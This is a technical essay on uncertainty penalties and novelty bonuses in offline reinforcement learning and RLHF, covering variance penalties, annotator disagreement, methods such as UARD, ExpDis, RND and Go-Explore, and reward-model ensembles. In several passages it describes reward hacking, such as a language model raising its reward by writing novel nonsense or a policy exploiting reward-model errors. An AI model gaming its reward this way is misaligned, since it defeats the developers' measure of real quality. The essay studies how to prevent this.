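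A penalty that measures noise should push a policy away from options that the data describe very well but whose outcomes vary. Suppose a dataset contains these two options:

| Option | Observations | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Variance | Standard deviation/$\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 10,000 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Steady | 25 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the penalty is the variance, the variable option scores 1.00 and the steady one 1.49, so the learner picks the steady one and loses an average of 0.5 per choice. If the penalty is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt N$, the scores are 1.99 and 1.48, and the learner picks the variable one. Pessimism is supposed to guard against error in the estimated mean, which the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt N$ measures. The variance measures how widely single outcomes spread around the mean.

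More data do not help the learner that subtracts the variance. After a million observations, the variance of the first option is still 1, while the other penalty has fallen to 0.001. New data normally correct false novelty under a bonus, but neither more visits nor more records reduce noise, so the error persists whether the variance is added as a bonus or subtracted as a penalty.

An agent that wrongly avoids noise is probably harder to detect than one that is drawn to it, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. It is easy to notice an agent that stands in front of a television for a million steps, but one that avoids a variable option in favor of a worse one looks sensibly cautious, and its records won't show the reward it gave up.

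A variance penalty can also be too small. If an option has only two records, both with reward 0.7, its measured variance is zero, so it gets no penalty even if it is the least-tested option in the dataset. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ does not fix this, because the penalty is still zero.

### Variance in its proper place

Bernstein-type penalties use the variance and avoid both problems. For rewards between 0 and 1, one standard version is

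$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V L}{n}}+\frac{7L}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the measured variance, $n$ the number of observations, and $L$ a logarithm that grows with the required confidence. The first term is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, up to a constant. The second term covers the chance that a small sample has understated the variance.

With $L=3.7$, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence, an option with standard deviation 0.1 and 10,000 observations gets a penalty of 0.0036. The Hoeffding formula, which ignores the variance, gives 0.0136. With 25 observations, the Bernstein penalty is 0.41 and the Hoeffding penalty 0.27, so accounting for the variance reduces the penalty only when there is enough data. With two identical records, the second term alone is 8.6. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so the option is in effect treated as unknown.

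Li, Shi and colleagues used a penalty of this type to reach the smallest possible sample size in offline learning. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) distinguish such instance-dependent results, which improve when the problem is easier, from worst-case ones. They note that until recently, tight bounds were unknown even for problems small enough to write out as a table.

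### Offline methods that penalize predicted variance

Several offline methods subtract a variance without dividing it by the amount of data. They train a model of the environment on the records, usually an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and then train the agent partly in that model. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) describes two of them. MOPO penalizes the variance of the predicted next state. MOBILE samples several next states from the model, computes the learning target for each (the reward plus the discounted value of that state), and penalizes the variance of the targets.

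As Akgül and colleagues note, the randomness in such a prediction can come from the environment itself or from errors in a model of a deterministic environment. The variance of an ensemble's prediction separates into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\tfrac1K\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1K\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where network $i$ of $K$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Suppose five networks all predict a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for a familiar, random transition. The total variance is 1, all of it noise. For an unfamiliar transition, they predict means of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total is 0.51, of which 0.50 is disagreement. A penalty on the total charges the familiar transition about twice as much as the unfamiliar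 one, and a penalty on the disagreement alone ranks them correctly.

MOBILE should be less affected than MOPO by a literal television. If the image on the screen has no effect on future rewards and the value network has learned this, all the sampled states have the same value, so the variance of the targets is zero. But MOBILE would still penalize a well-understood gamble. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and the discount is 0.99, the variance of the targets is 24.5, no matter how many records there are.

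The guarantee behind these methods does not rule out the problem. In Akgül and colleagues' version, the penalty must be at least as large as the gap between the target from one sampled next state and the average target over all possible next states. In a random environment, this gap stays as large as the noise, so this version can require a variance-sized penalty. The resulting limit on the loss then never shrinks with more data. Jin and colleagues' condition instead applies to an estimate fitted to all the records, whose error does shrink.

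Akgül and colleagues improve on MOBILE by calculating the variance of the target directly, with two passes through the value network, instead of estimating it from samples. This makes training converge faster, but the more precise variance still does not separate noise from disagreement.

Scores on the usual benchmarks cannot reveal this fault because the walking and running robots in D4RL follow deterministic physics. The true next state has no variance, so any variance the model predicts comes from its own limitations. A direct test would add randomness to some well-recorded transitions, add more records of them, and check whether the agent keeps avoiding them. Without such an offline experiment, the prediction is supported only by the formulas.

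### Disagreement between annotators

In RLHF, the noise comes largely from human raters. Suppose raters split evenly on one pair of responses after four comparisons and on another pair after 10,000. If $p$ is the share who prefer the first response in a pair, the variance of a single judgment is $p(1-p)=0.25$ for both pairs. The standard error of the estimated reward gap is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, which is 1.0 after four comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. A penalty on the variance of judgments is the same for both pairs, although the first gap is still very uncertain and the second is known precisely.

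Unanimous ratings cause the reverse error. If all three raters prefer the same response, the measured randomness is zero, and so is a penalty based on it.

A penalty can pick up this noise unintentionally. A developer might train a reward model on several people's ratings of each response, so that it outputs a mean and a spread. The spread then largely reflects how much people disagree. The pessimistic reward under a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared spread, so a contested response loses the same amount whether ten people rated it or ten thousand. One prediction from this formula is that a language model trained on this reward will drift away from jokes, strong opinions and unusual styles, which some people love and others dislike, and toward responses that nobody objects to.

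Ensembles of reward models are less prone to this error. If each member only predicts a mean, their predictions should converge to a 50/50 split as the number of comparisons grows.

### Penalizing disagreement on purpose

Some people may want a penalty on disagreement. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a method, UARD, that penalizes both kinds of uncertainty. It divides the value of an action by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

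$$J(s,a)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimate of an ensemble of value functions, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of their estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the annotators' rewards for the same action. The constants are $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, so the divisor is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with $\mu=10$ drops to 5 if either standard deviation is 1 and the other is 0. More data can remove the penalty from $\sigma_m$ but not the one from $\sigma_h$.

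The justification for the deduction is risk aversion. A risk-averse person values an uncertain reward at its mean minus a multiple of its variance. Suppose everyone rates one response 8 out of 10, while 85% of people rate another response 10 and the rest rate it 0. The second has a higher mean, 8.5, but its variance is 12.75. If the multiple is 0.05, its adjusted value is about 7.9, which is lower than the first response's 8. The people who would hate the second response get no benefit from the pleasure it gives others, so a developer can reasonably decide to avoid it. That decision does not depend on the number of ratings, so the deduction should not shrink as more ratings come in.

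The coefficient on a penalty for missing data depends on how wrong the estimate could be, while the coefficient on a penalty for disagreement among raters reflects how much average satisfaction a developer will give up to avoid very bad outcomes for a minority. Combining the two penalties into one number hides which one caused the deduction and whether collecting more ratings would help, so it seems better to measure missing data and disagreement separately, even if both count against a response.

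Disagreement between annotators is also an imperfect measure of risk to users. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button adds to $\sigma_h$, but that mistake harms no user. Singha acknowledges that fatigue, bias and changing preferences shape real feedback, which the study only simulates.

The experiments mostly use small grid worlds. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, but it can also collect a misleading reward of 4 from "trap" squares that it is supposed to avoid. In an ablation study, the number of trap visits was as follows:

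| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but does not discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for value disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

This is weak evidence that annotator disagreement is a useful warning sign, because the simulation makes annotators disagree most on the traps. All three annotators report the true reward plus random noise, and the noisiest one has a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the $\sigma_h$ term marks the traps by design. The term would not help if people agreed that a trap looked good, or disagreed about something harmless. The effect sizes are also uncertain. For the same 10-by-10 grid, Singha reports 10 trap visits for UARD in one comparison and 274 in another, although the reduction relative to the baseline is about 93% in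 both.

The division also causes a problem when values are negative. An action worth −10 with no uncertainty scores −10, while an equally bad action with a total uncertainty of 1 scores −5. The discount then acts as a bonus, and the agent prefers the more uncertain action. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. Other methods avoid this by subtracting a penalty.

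### Novel nonsense

Reversing the attraction to noise is not always harmful. Random strings of words are a language model's version of the television with endless images, because almost all of them are new. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) treats the attraction to such strings as a problem under a bonus. The same reasoning suggests that a penalty would be useful here, because it would push the model away from them.

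They train language models on math problems whose answers a program can check. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. They add an RND bonus, computed from the language model's own hidden states at three depths and averaged over the words of the response. When they paid this bonus on every response, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward "simply by generating novel garbage." (They give no figures for this.)

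The set-up suggests how this happens. The program samples 16 attempts at each problem. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same correctness score, so apart from a penalty for excessive length, they differ only in novelty, and training favors the most novel wrong answer. With a bonus weight of 0.5, a wrong answer even earns a higher total reward than a correct one if its novelty score is more than 4 points higher.

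Punjwani and Goldblum therefore pay the bonus only on correct answers:

$$r=r_{\text{correct}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]+r_{\text{overlong}},$$

where the last term is a charge between 0 and −1 for very long responses. A correct answer now always earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, however large $\lambda$ is.

This stopped nonsense from earning the bonus, but the bonus still did some harm. Models trained this way did slightly worse at math than models trained without the bonus, and fell below their starting point on tests of general knowledge and other abilities. The checker rewards only math, so it cannot correct damage elsewhere. The bonus also increased the variety of answers. With $\lambda=2$, the smaller Qwen model averaged 23.6 different final answers per competition problem over repeated attempts, compared with 8.9 before training. Each problem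 has only one correct answer, so most of these different answers were wrong.

Their solution, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), keeps the novelty-seeking model apart from the one that people will use:

1. They train one or more copies of the starting model, called explorers, with the bonus on correct answers.
2. They discard every explorer response that is wrong, too long or stuck in a repetitive loop, and keep the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
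3. They train a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, to imitate these solutions.
4. They continue training the student with rewards for correctness only.

The student can then serve as the starting model for another round. DAPO, the comparison method, is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models that uses only the correctness reward and the length penalty. It ran for the same total of 300 reinforcement learning steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over five math benchmarks.

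| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

On one competition benchmark, the smallest model's gain depended on the filter. It solved 52.8% of problems after the full procedure and 50.1% after plain DAPO, but only 49.8% when the student imitated unfiltered explorer responses before its own training. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus or a distance to the nearest earlier responses lowered the average by at most 1.6 points, so the gains do not depend on one novelty measure.

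It is less clear how much of the gain comes from novelty. The tabulated ablations do not include the same pipeline with the bonus set to zero, and that pipeline would also give the student short, correct solutions to imitate. The models are also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the gains are all in math.

The novelty that makes nonsense attractive under a bonus becomes useful under a penalty. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a string of nonsense a score of 3 and a good, ordinary response a score of 2, and their novelty scores are 5 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, a bonus raises the scores to 5.5 and 2.5, so the nonsense wins by 3 points instead of 1. A penalty lowers them to 0.5 and 1.5, and the good response wins. If the reference data contain no nonsense, it never becomes familiar and the penalty remains, as it should. Yu and colleagues' best-of-N results fit this account,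 since their penalty moved badly formatted responses far down the ranking.

But the same penalty would lower the scores of the rare correct solutions that Punjwani and Goldblum train explorers to find. One with a reward of 2 and a novelty score of 4 would end up at 0, below the nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum could restrict their bonus to correct answers because a program checks the math. In RLHF, the only automatic check is the reward model, and its scores are least reliable on unfamiliar responses, so it can't safely be used to choose which of them deserve a bonus.

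Where a program or person can check responses, a developer could similarly limit the penalty to novel responses that neither has confirmed. The score of a confirmed response no longer depends on how well the reward model generalizes, so the penalty has no error left to guard against. This is also an inference, and the experiments on ExpDis do not test it.

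## Fading bonuses, and what they become under a penalty

Noise keeps a novelty signal high after there is nothing left to learn, but the signal can also fall too early. A bonus has to fall eventually, or the agent would keep exploring and never settle on the rewards it had found. But the agent needs time to learn how to use a discovery, and the bonus may fade before it does.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) used a test called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. In a grid with 30 rows, an agent that moves at random gets there about once in a billion attempts.

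Suppose a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ brings the agent to the corner. With the one-step updates in Murphy's column of squares, the value of the reward moves back one square per episode, so the agent must repeat the path about 30 times before the value reaches the start. By then the bonus on each square of the path has fallen to 0.18. If the bonus fades faster than that, the agent may stop taking the path, because each move to the right still earns a negative reward.

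Schäfer and colleagues varied the size of several bonuses and how fast they faded. Slowly fading bonuses disrupted training, and quickly fading ones did little for exploration. The right setting depends on the task, so researchers usually search for it. Schäfer and colleagues point out that this search is itself a kind of exploration, and that the settings it finds may steer the agent toward the solution, making the method look better than it is.

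### How fast a learned bonus falls

With exact counts, the bonus is a known function of the number of visits $n$. RND's bonus falls as its predictor trains, so the rate depends on the network and its training. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, call this rate "not well defined". They trained RND on 100 states from an agent's stored experience and tracked the bonus for five of them as visits increased. States with the same number of visits received very different bonuses.

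Their own method, random distribution distillation (RDD), makes the rate at which the bonus fades predictable. Each time a state appears, the program draws a label from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictor learns to output it. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and $\mu$. After $n$ visits, the best prediction is the average of the $n$ labels, so the expected bonus is $\sigma^2/n$. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, RDD reduces to RND. Yang and colleagues' method, which uses many target networks, approaches RDD as the number of networks grows, but its estimate is sometimes negative, which a squared distance can't be. If the predictor learned the average of the labels perfectly, averaging over 256 outputs would keep the typical error of the estimate to about 9%. In practice the predictor learns it imperfectly, and the remaining error adds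 to the bonus.

In the same test on five states, RDD's bonus closely followed $1/n$, which falls faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of count-based exploration. At the $1/n$ rate, the bonus after 100 visits is a hundredth of its first value instead of a tenth, and the bonuses over those visits add up to 5.2 times the first one instead of 18.6 times. RDD still averaged 8,239 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 5,494 for RND and 6,829 for Yang and colleagues' method, though it scored lower than Yang and colleagues' method on another Atari game, *Gravitar*. RDD also changes the bonus for states the agent has never seen, so these scores do not isolate the effect of a predictable rate.

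### Losing the way back

Fading can also leave an agent with no reason to return to a place it has only partly explored. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) call this detachment. Suppose an agent explores the first 50 squares of a corridor on the left, then happens to go right and stays on that side for a long time. Those 50 squares now give almost no bonus, and the unexplored part of the corridor is 50 steps away.

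Strehl and Littman's method would still send the agent back to that region, because it keeps an estimate for every state and updates all of them together. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 at the start. A neural network that trains on recent experience may have lost both the region's high value and the way to reach it.

Ecoffet and colleagues' method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached, with similar ones grouped into cells. It picks a cell, restores the game to that state, explores from there with random actions and adds any new cells to the archive. It then trains a policy on the best routes. This policy averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best earlier method had scored 11,618, and 6,954 on *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had scored nothing. Restoring a saved state requires a simulator,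 but another version of Go-Explore uses a trained policy to return to the chosen cell.

In Ecoffet and colleagues' robot experiment, a simulated arm had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus, computed over the same cells that Go-Explore used, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues blame derailment, in which an agent's random exploratory moves stop it from returning to the place where it was going to start exploring. The result is not evidence of detachment, because the arm never learned to grasp reliably and so could not reach most of the cells.

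Another remedy is to keep the bonus from disappearing. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) trains agents on bonuses alone, so every policy is equally good once all the bonuses reach zero. Resetting the counts at the start of each episode does not solve this. In the paper's example, the agent can go either to a dead end, where it stays, or to a pair of squares, where it moves back and forth. A count-based bonus gives more reward for variety, so if the counts restart every episode, the agent always chooses the pair and never visits the dead end. Parisi and colleagues therefore reset the counts at random, with a probability per step of at most one minus the discount. At a discount of 0.99, that is at most one reset every 100 steps on average. The counts often carry over between episodes, so the agent has a reason to try the option it took less often.

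Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, address a different part of the problem, which is that a fading bonus makes the same square worth 1 today and 0.1 later for a reason the agent cannot observe. They compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps, which looks erratic to an agent that doesn't know the time. Their method, SOFE, adds the counts, or the matrix for an elliptical bonus, to the agent's description of its state, so that the reward depends only on things the agent can observe. This greatly increases the number of possible states, but they expect a network to handle that better than a changing reward. In their experiments, SOFE improved exploration with several kinds of bonus.

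Schäfer and colleagues instead train two policies. One collects data and receives the bonus, while the other learns from the same data using only the real rewards. The second policy reached higher scores than single-policy agents in some tasks, with up to about 40% fewer interactions, and it depended less on how fast the bonus faded. But it learns from data that another policy collected, which is the central difficulty of offline learning. Its results varied in several tasks, and Schäfer and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing it for moving away from the exploring policy, which is a form of pessimism.

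### A penalty that never fades

Several published penalties use reference data that never change. Nikulin and colleagues train their RND predictor on the offline dataset and freeze it before training the policy. Yu and colleagues train their predictor once and count this as a practical advantage over curiosity, which needs continual training. Miao and colleagues measure distance from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. With a frozen reference, each input has a fixed penalty, so the objective doesn't shift during training and the penalty can't fade.

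A penalty based on a fixed count also can't fade when it should. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Option A has 100 observations averaging 0.60, and option B has 4 averaging 0.70, but B is really worth 0.90. Other people then try B 1,000 times and get an average of 0.90. If the estimate of B's value is updated but the count stays at 4, B scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the agent still prefers A, which scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. With an updated count, B scores 0.87.

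Updating the count does not help if the agent must collect the new data itself, because each time it takes A, only A's penalty shrinks. If A is worth 0.60, its lower bound rises from 0.50 to 0.59 after 10,000 more choices, while B's stays at 0.20. The agent becomes less likely to try B, and would switch only if A's lower bound fell below 0.20.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) proves that this can lead to large losses. In offline-to-online learning, an agent starts with a fixed dataset and then collects more data by acting. The paper constructs a case in which the best option has the fewest records and all other options always give the same reward. If the lower-bound rule does not pick the best option on its first choice, it never will, because nothing can lower its estimates of the others. Its worst-case loss therefore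 grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the upper-bound rule's loss eventually grows only with the square root of that number.

The pessimist does better at first if the data are concentrated on a few options. An optimist with a single choice may then take the option with the fewest records and never get to use what it learns. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that follows the optimistic rule when an exploration budget is positive and the pessimistic rule otherwise. The budget compares the lower bounds of exploratory choices with a benchmark slightly below the best lower bound in the original data, and it adds a small allowance for every cautious choice, including those still to come. With A and B, $c=1$ and an allowance at the low end of the range that worked best in their experiments, the algorithm stays on A if it has 13 choices or fewer and tries B at once if it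 has 14 or more.

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues against a gradual switch from pessimism to optimism and instead recommends choosing each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and nothing else is known, B has about a 65% chance of being better than A, so the agent would take B about 65% of the time at first. This method never rules out an option completely, but it takes B often even when the agent will choose only once.

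Experiments with simulated robots give some support to the prediction that pessimism hinders later learning. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a pool of offline policies that balanced predicted reward against uncertainty in different ways, then let them learn online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the records, but the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction, noise and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

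The paper's comparison of complete methods supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. MBPO, which trained from scratch for 100,000 online steps, averaged 71.9 on the unchanged tasks and 59.4 on the altered ones. The best averages among three methods that had first trained offline were 65.7 and 44.9. Offline training was therefore less useful on the altered tasks, but MBPO also learns a model of its environment, which the other three do not, and it scored higher on the unchanged tasks too.

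HiP3, the paper's proposed method, averaged 88.6 and 77.3. It keeps five policies from the pool and chooses one at each step by estimated reward plus an elliptical bonus, so it is optimistic in choosing a policy even if that policy is itself cautious. A version with only one policy averaged lower in all 12 altered settings.

These experiments show that caution learned offline can persist in the policy after it starts to collect data, but they do not test a frozen penalty directly. A closer test would start with too few records of a good action, let the agent collect data with the old penalty still in place, and check whether it ever takes that action.

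### A penalty that fades without evidence

Retraining the novelty estimator during RLHF is a poor fix if it trains on the responses that the language model writes, because it then counts visits, while the reliability of the reward model depends on labels, meaning human judgments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a reward each time it visits a state, so the number of visits equals the number of observed rewards. In RLHF the two numbers differ, because nobody judges most of the responses written during training.

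Suppose A and B are two kinds of response, with true values of 0.60 and 0.50. B has 4 labels, so its penalty should be 0.50, which lowers its estimated reward from 0.70 to a score of 0.20. If the estimator counts visits instead of labels, B overtakes A's score of 0.50 after only 22 more B responses. A policy that writes B 1% of the time would reach that point after about 2,200 responses. After 10,000 visits, B's score is 0.69, and the policy chooses B even though A is better.

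In practice A's penalty fades too, but this doesn't fix the policy. After 10,000 visits each, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.69. Once every penalty has faded, the policy prefers the option with the highest estimate, as it would have without the penalties. Suppose the policy trains under a KL penalty of weight 0.1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often. With the correct scores of 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B, the policy writes B about 5% of the time. With the scores after 10,000 visits, it writes B 73% of the time, although nobody has judged any more responses.

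A penalty must depend on the number of labels. A bonus can depend on the number of visits if each visit returns a reward, as in a game. If developers use the bonus to decide which responses people judge, it should also depend on the number of labels, because otherwise a response could lose its bonus before anyone had looked at it.

This is a deduction from the formulas, but published methods come close to having the problem. Bai and colleagues' PBRL, for example, treats actions that the policy only proposes as if they were recorded data, though it partly offsets this by giving them artificially low targets.

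A method for RLHF that does update its reference data during training is the probabilistic uncertain reward model (PURM) of Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. The penalty is the average overlap between this distribution and those of the policy's most recent responses, none of which people have judged. For two normal distributions with standard deviations $s$ and $t$, whose means differ by $d$ and whose variances add up to $v$, the overlap is

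$$\sqrt{2st/v}\;\,e^{-d^2/(4v)},$$

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart.

Suppose the reward model gives every recent response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 has an overlap of only 0.14. The second response therefore gets the smaller penalty, although unusually high scores like this are the most likely to be mistakes. Even if the reward model is much less sure of that response and gives it a standard deviation of 4, the overlap is still only 0.54. Later, when the policy mostly writes responses with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, their overlap rises to 1.

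PURM's penalty therefore changes with the policy, without any new labels, but in this example it grows instead of fading. It measures overlap between scores, not novelty, so it is not a test of the prediction about visit counts. Sun and colleagues found that a language model's win rate peaked at about 600 steps when it was trained with a standard reward model, but kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum when it was trained with the penalty.

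Iterated RLHF avoids the problem if people judge new responses in each round. In Xiong and colleagues' online method, for example, the matrix that measures uncertainty adds up only pairs that people have compared, so it counts labels. The sources of reference data differ widely:

| Method | Reference data | Changes while the policy trains or chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-RND (Nikulin and colleagues) | Recorded states and actions | No |
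| Caution (Yu and colleagues) | The language model's own answers, unlabeled | No |
| InfoRM's penalty (Miao and colleagues) | Responses of the starting model | No |
| PURM (Sun and colleagues) | Scores of the policy's latest responses | Yes, without new labels |
| Xiong and colleagues' online method | Responses that people compared | Yes, with new labels |

Freezing the predictor only stops the policy from making more answers look familiar during training. Yu and colleagues' predictor still treats whatever the language model often writes as familiar, even if people never judged anything like it. If the reward model overrates a common kind of answer, the penalty will not correct the error.

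A direct test would train a language model twice against the same reward model, with an RND penalty each time. One run would freeze the predictor, and the other would keep training it on the policy's responses. If the argument is right, the second run should start out like the first and later show the same overoptimization as training without a penalty.

### When unknown inputs look known

A penalty can also vanish for responses that the policy has never written, if the predictor generalizes to them. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, describe the loss of RND's signal over time as a kind of generalization. They found that the signal responded to large changes in the state but hardly to small ones. They therefore also train the target network, so that its outputs for similar states move further apart and the predictor has more to learn. This improved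 exploration in games with rare rewards.

A target that keeps learning would cause problems for a penalty, because the penalty on a recorded action could change even though the data had not. A developer could avoid this by training the target first and then freezing it. Nikulin and colleagues address overgeneralization by making the predictor no larger than its target, and their target stays fixed.

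RDD could have a more extreme version of this fault. Its best setting gives the labels an average of 1. An untrained predictor outputs something near 0, so unseen states start with a bonus of about 1. But if the average is the same for every state, the predictor can learn to output 1 everywhere, including for unseen states. Their bonus would be close to zero, lower than the bonus for a state visited a few times, because that state's labels still pull its prediction away from 1. An explorer would eventually miss some new states, and a penalty that used RDD would have almost no effect on the least familiar actions. This follows from the formula, but Fang and colleagues tested RDD only as a bonus.

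The same failure does much more harm in a penalty than in a bonus, because maximizing a score steers a policy toward the places where the penalty fails. Suppose a familiar response is worth 1 and the reward model scores it correctly. Another 1,000 unfamiliar responses are worth 0, and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of 3 on each, an unfamiliar response outscores the familiar one only if its error exceeds 4. The chance that at least one of them does is about 3%.

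If the predictor wrongly treats 10 of the 1,000 as familiar, those 10 get no penalty. An error above 1 is then enough for any of them to win, and the chance of choosing a worthless response rises to about 83%. An explorer that receives a bonus would, with the same mistake, ignore 10 of 1,000 new responses and still have a reason to try the other 990. The example assumes independent errors, which probably overstates how varied real responses are, but the difference between the two cases is large.

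Ensembles of reward models fail in this way when their members make the same mistake. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that using the lowest score in the ensemble protects against overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. If each of five models had an independent 20% chance of overestimating a response, all five would do so for about one response in 3,000. If they all learned the same error from the same data, they would do so for one response in five, and adding more models would not help. A penalty on the variance of their scores would also fail, because the models would agree.

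Sun and colleagues provide some evidence of such agreement. They trained five reward models separately from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured the spread of the five scores on ordinary chat data and on five datasets from other areas, covering mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. The spread was about the same everywhere, so it could not be used to detect unfamiliar material. PURM's uncertainty, by contrast, was lower on the chat data than on the rest.

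However, agreement on unfamiliar material is a fault only if the models are wrong about it. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses where the better one is known, the same ensemble's average score was higher for the better response in 96.4% of the reasoning pairs and 96.1% of the ordinary chat pairs, but in only 50.2% of a harder set of chat pairs, which is no better than guessing. A low spread on mathematics may therefore have been partly justified, and the more serious errors may lie in familiar-looking chat. Miao and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, so the members' errors are evidently not all shared. Finding out how many are would require comparing the spread with the actual errors, one response at a time.
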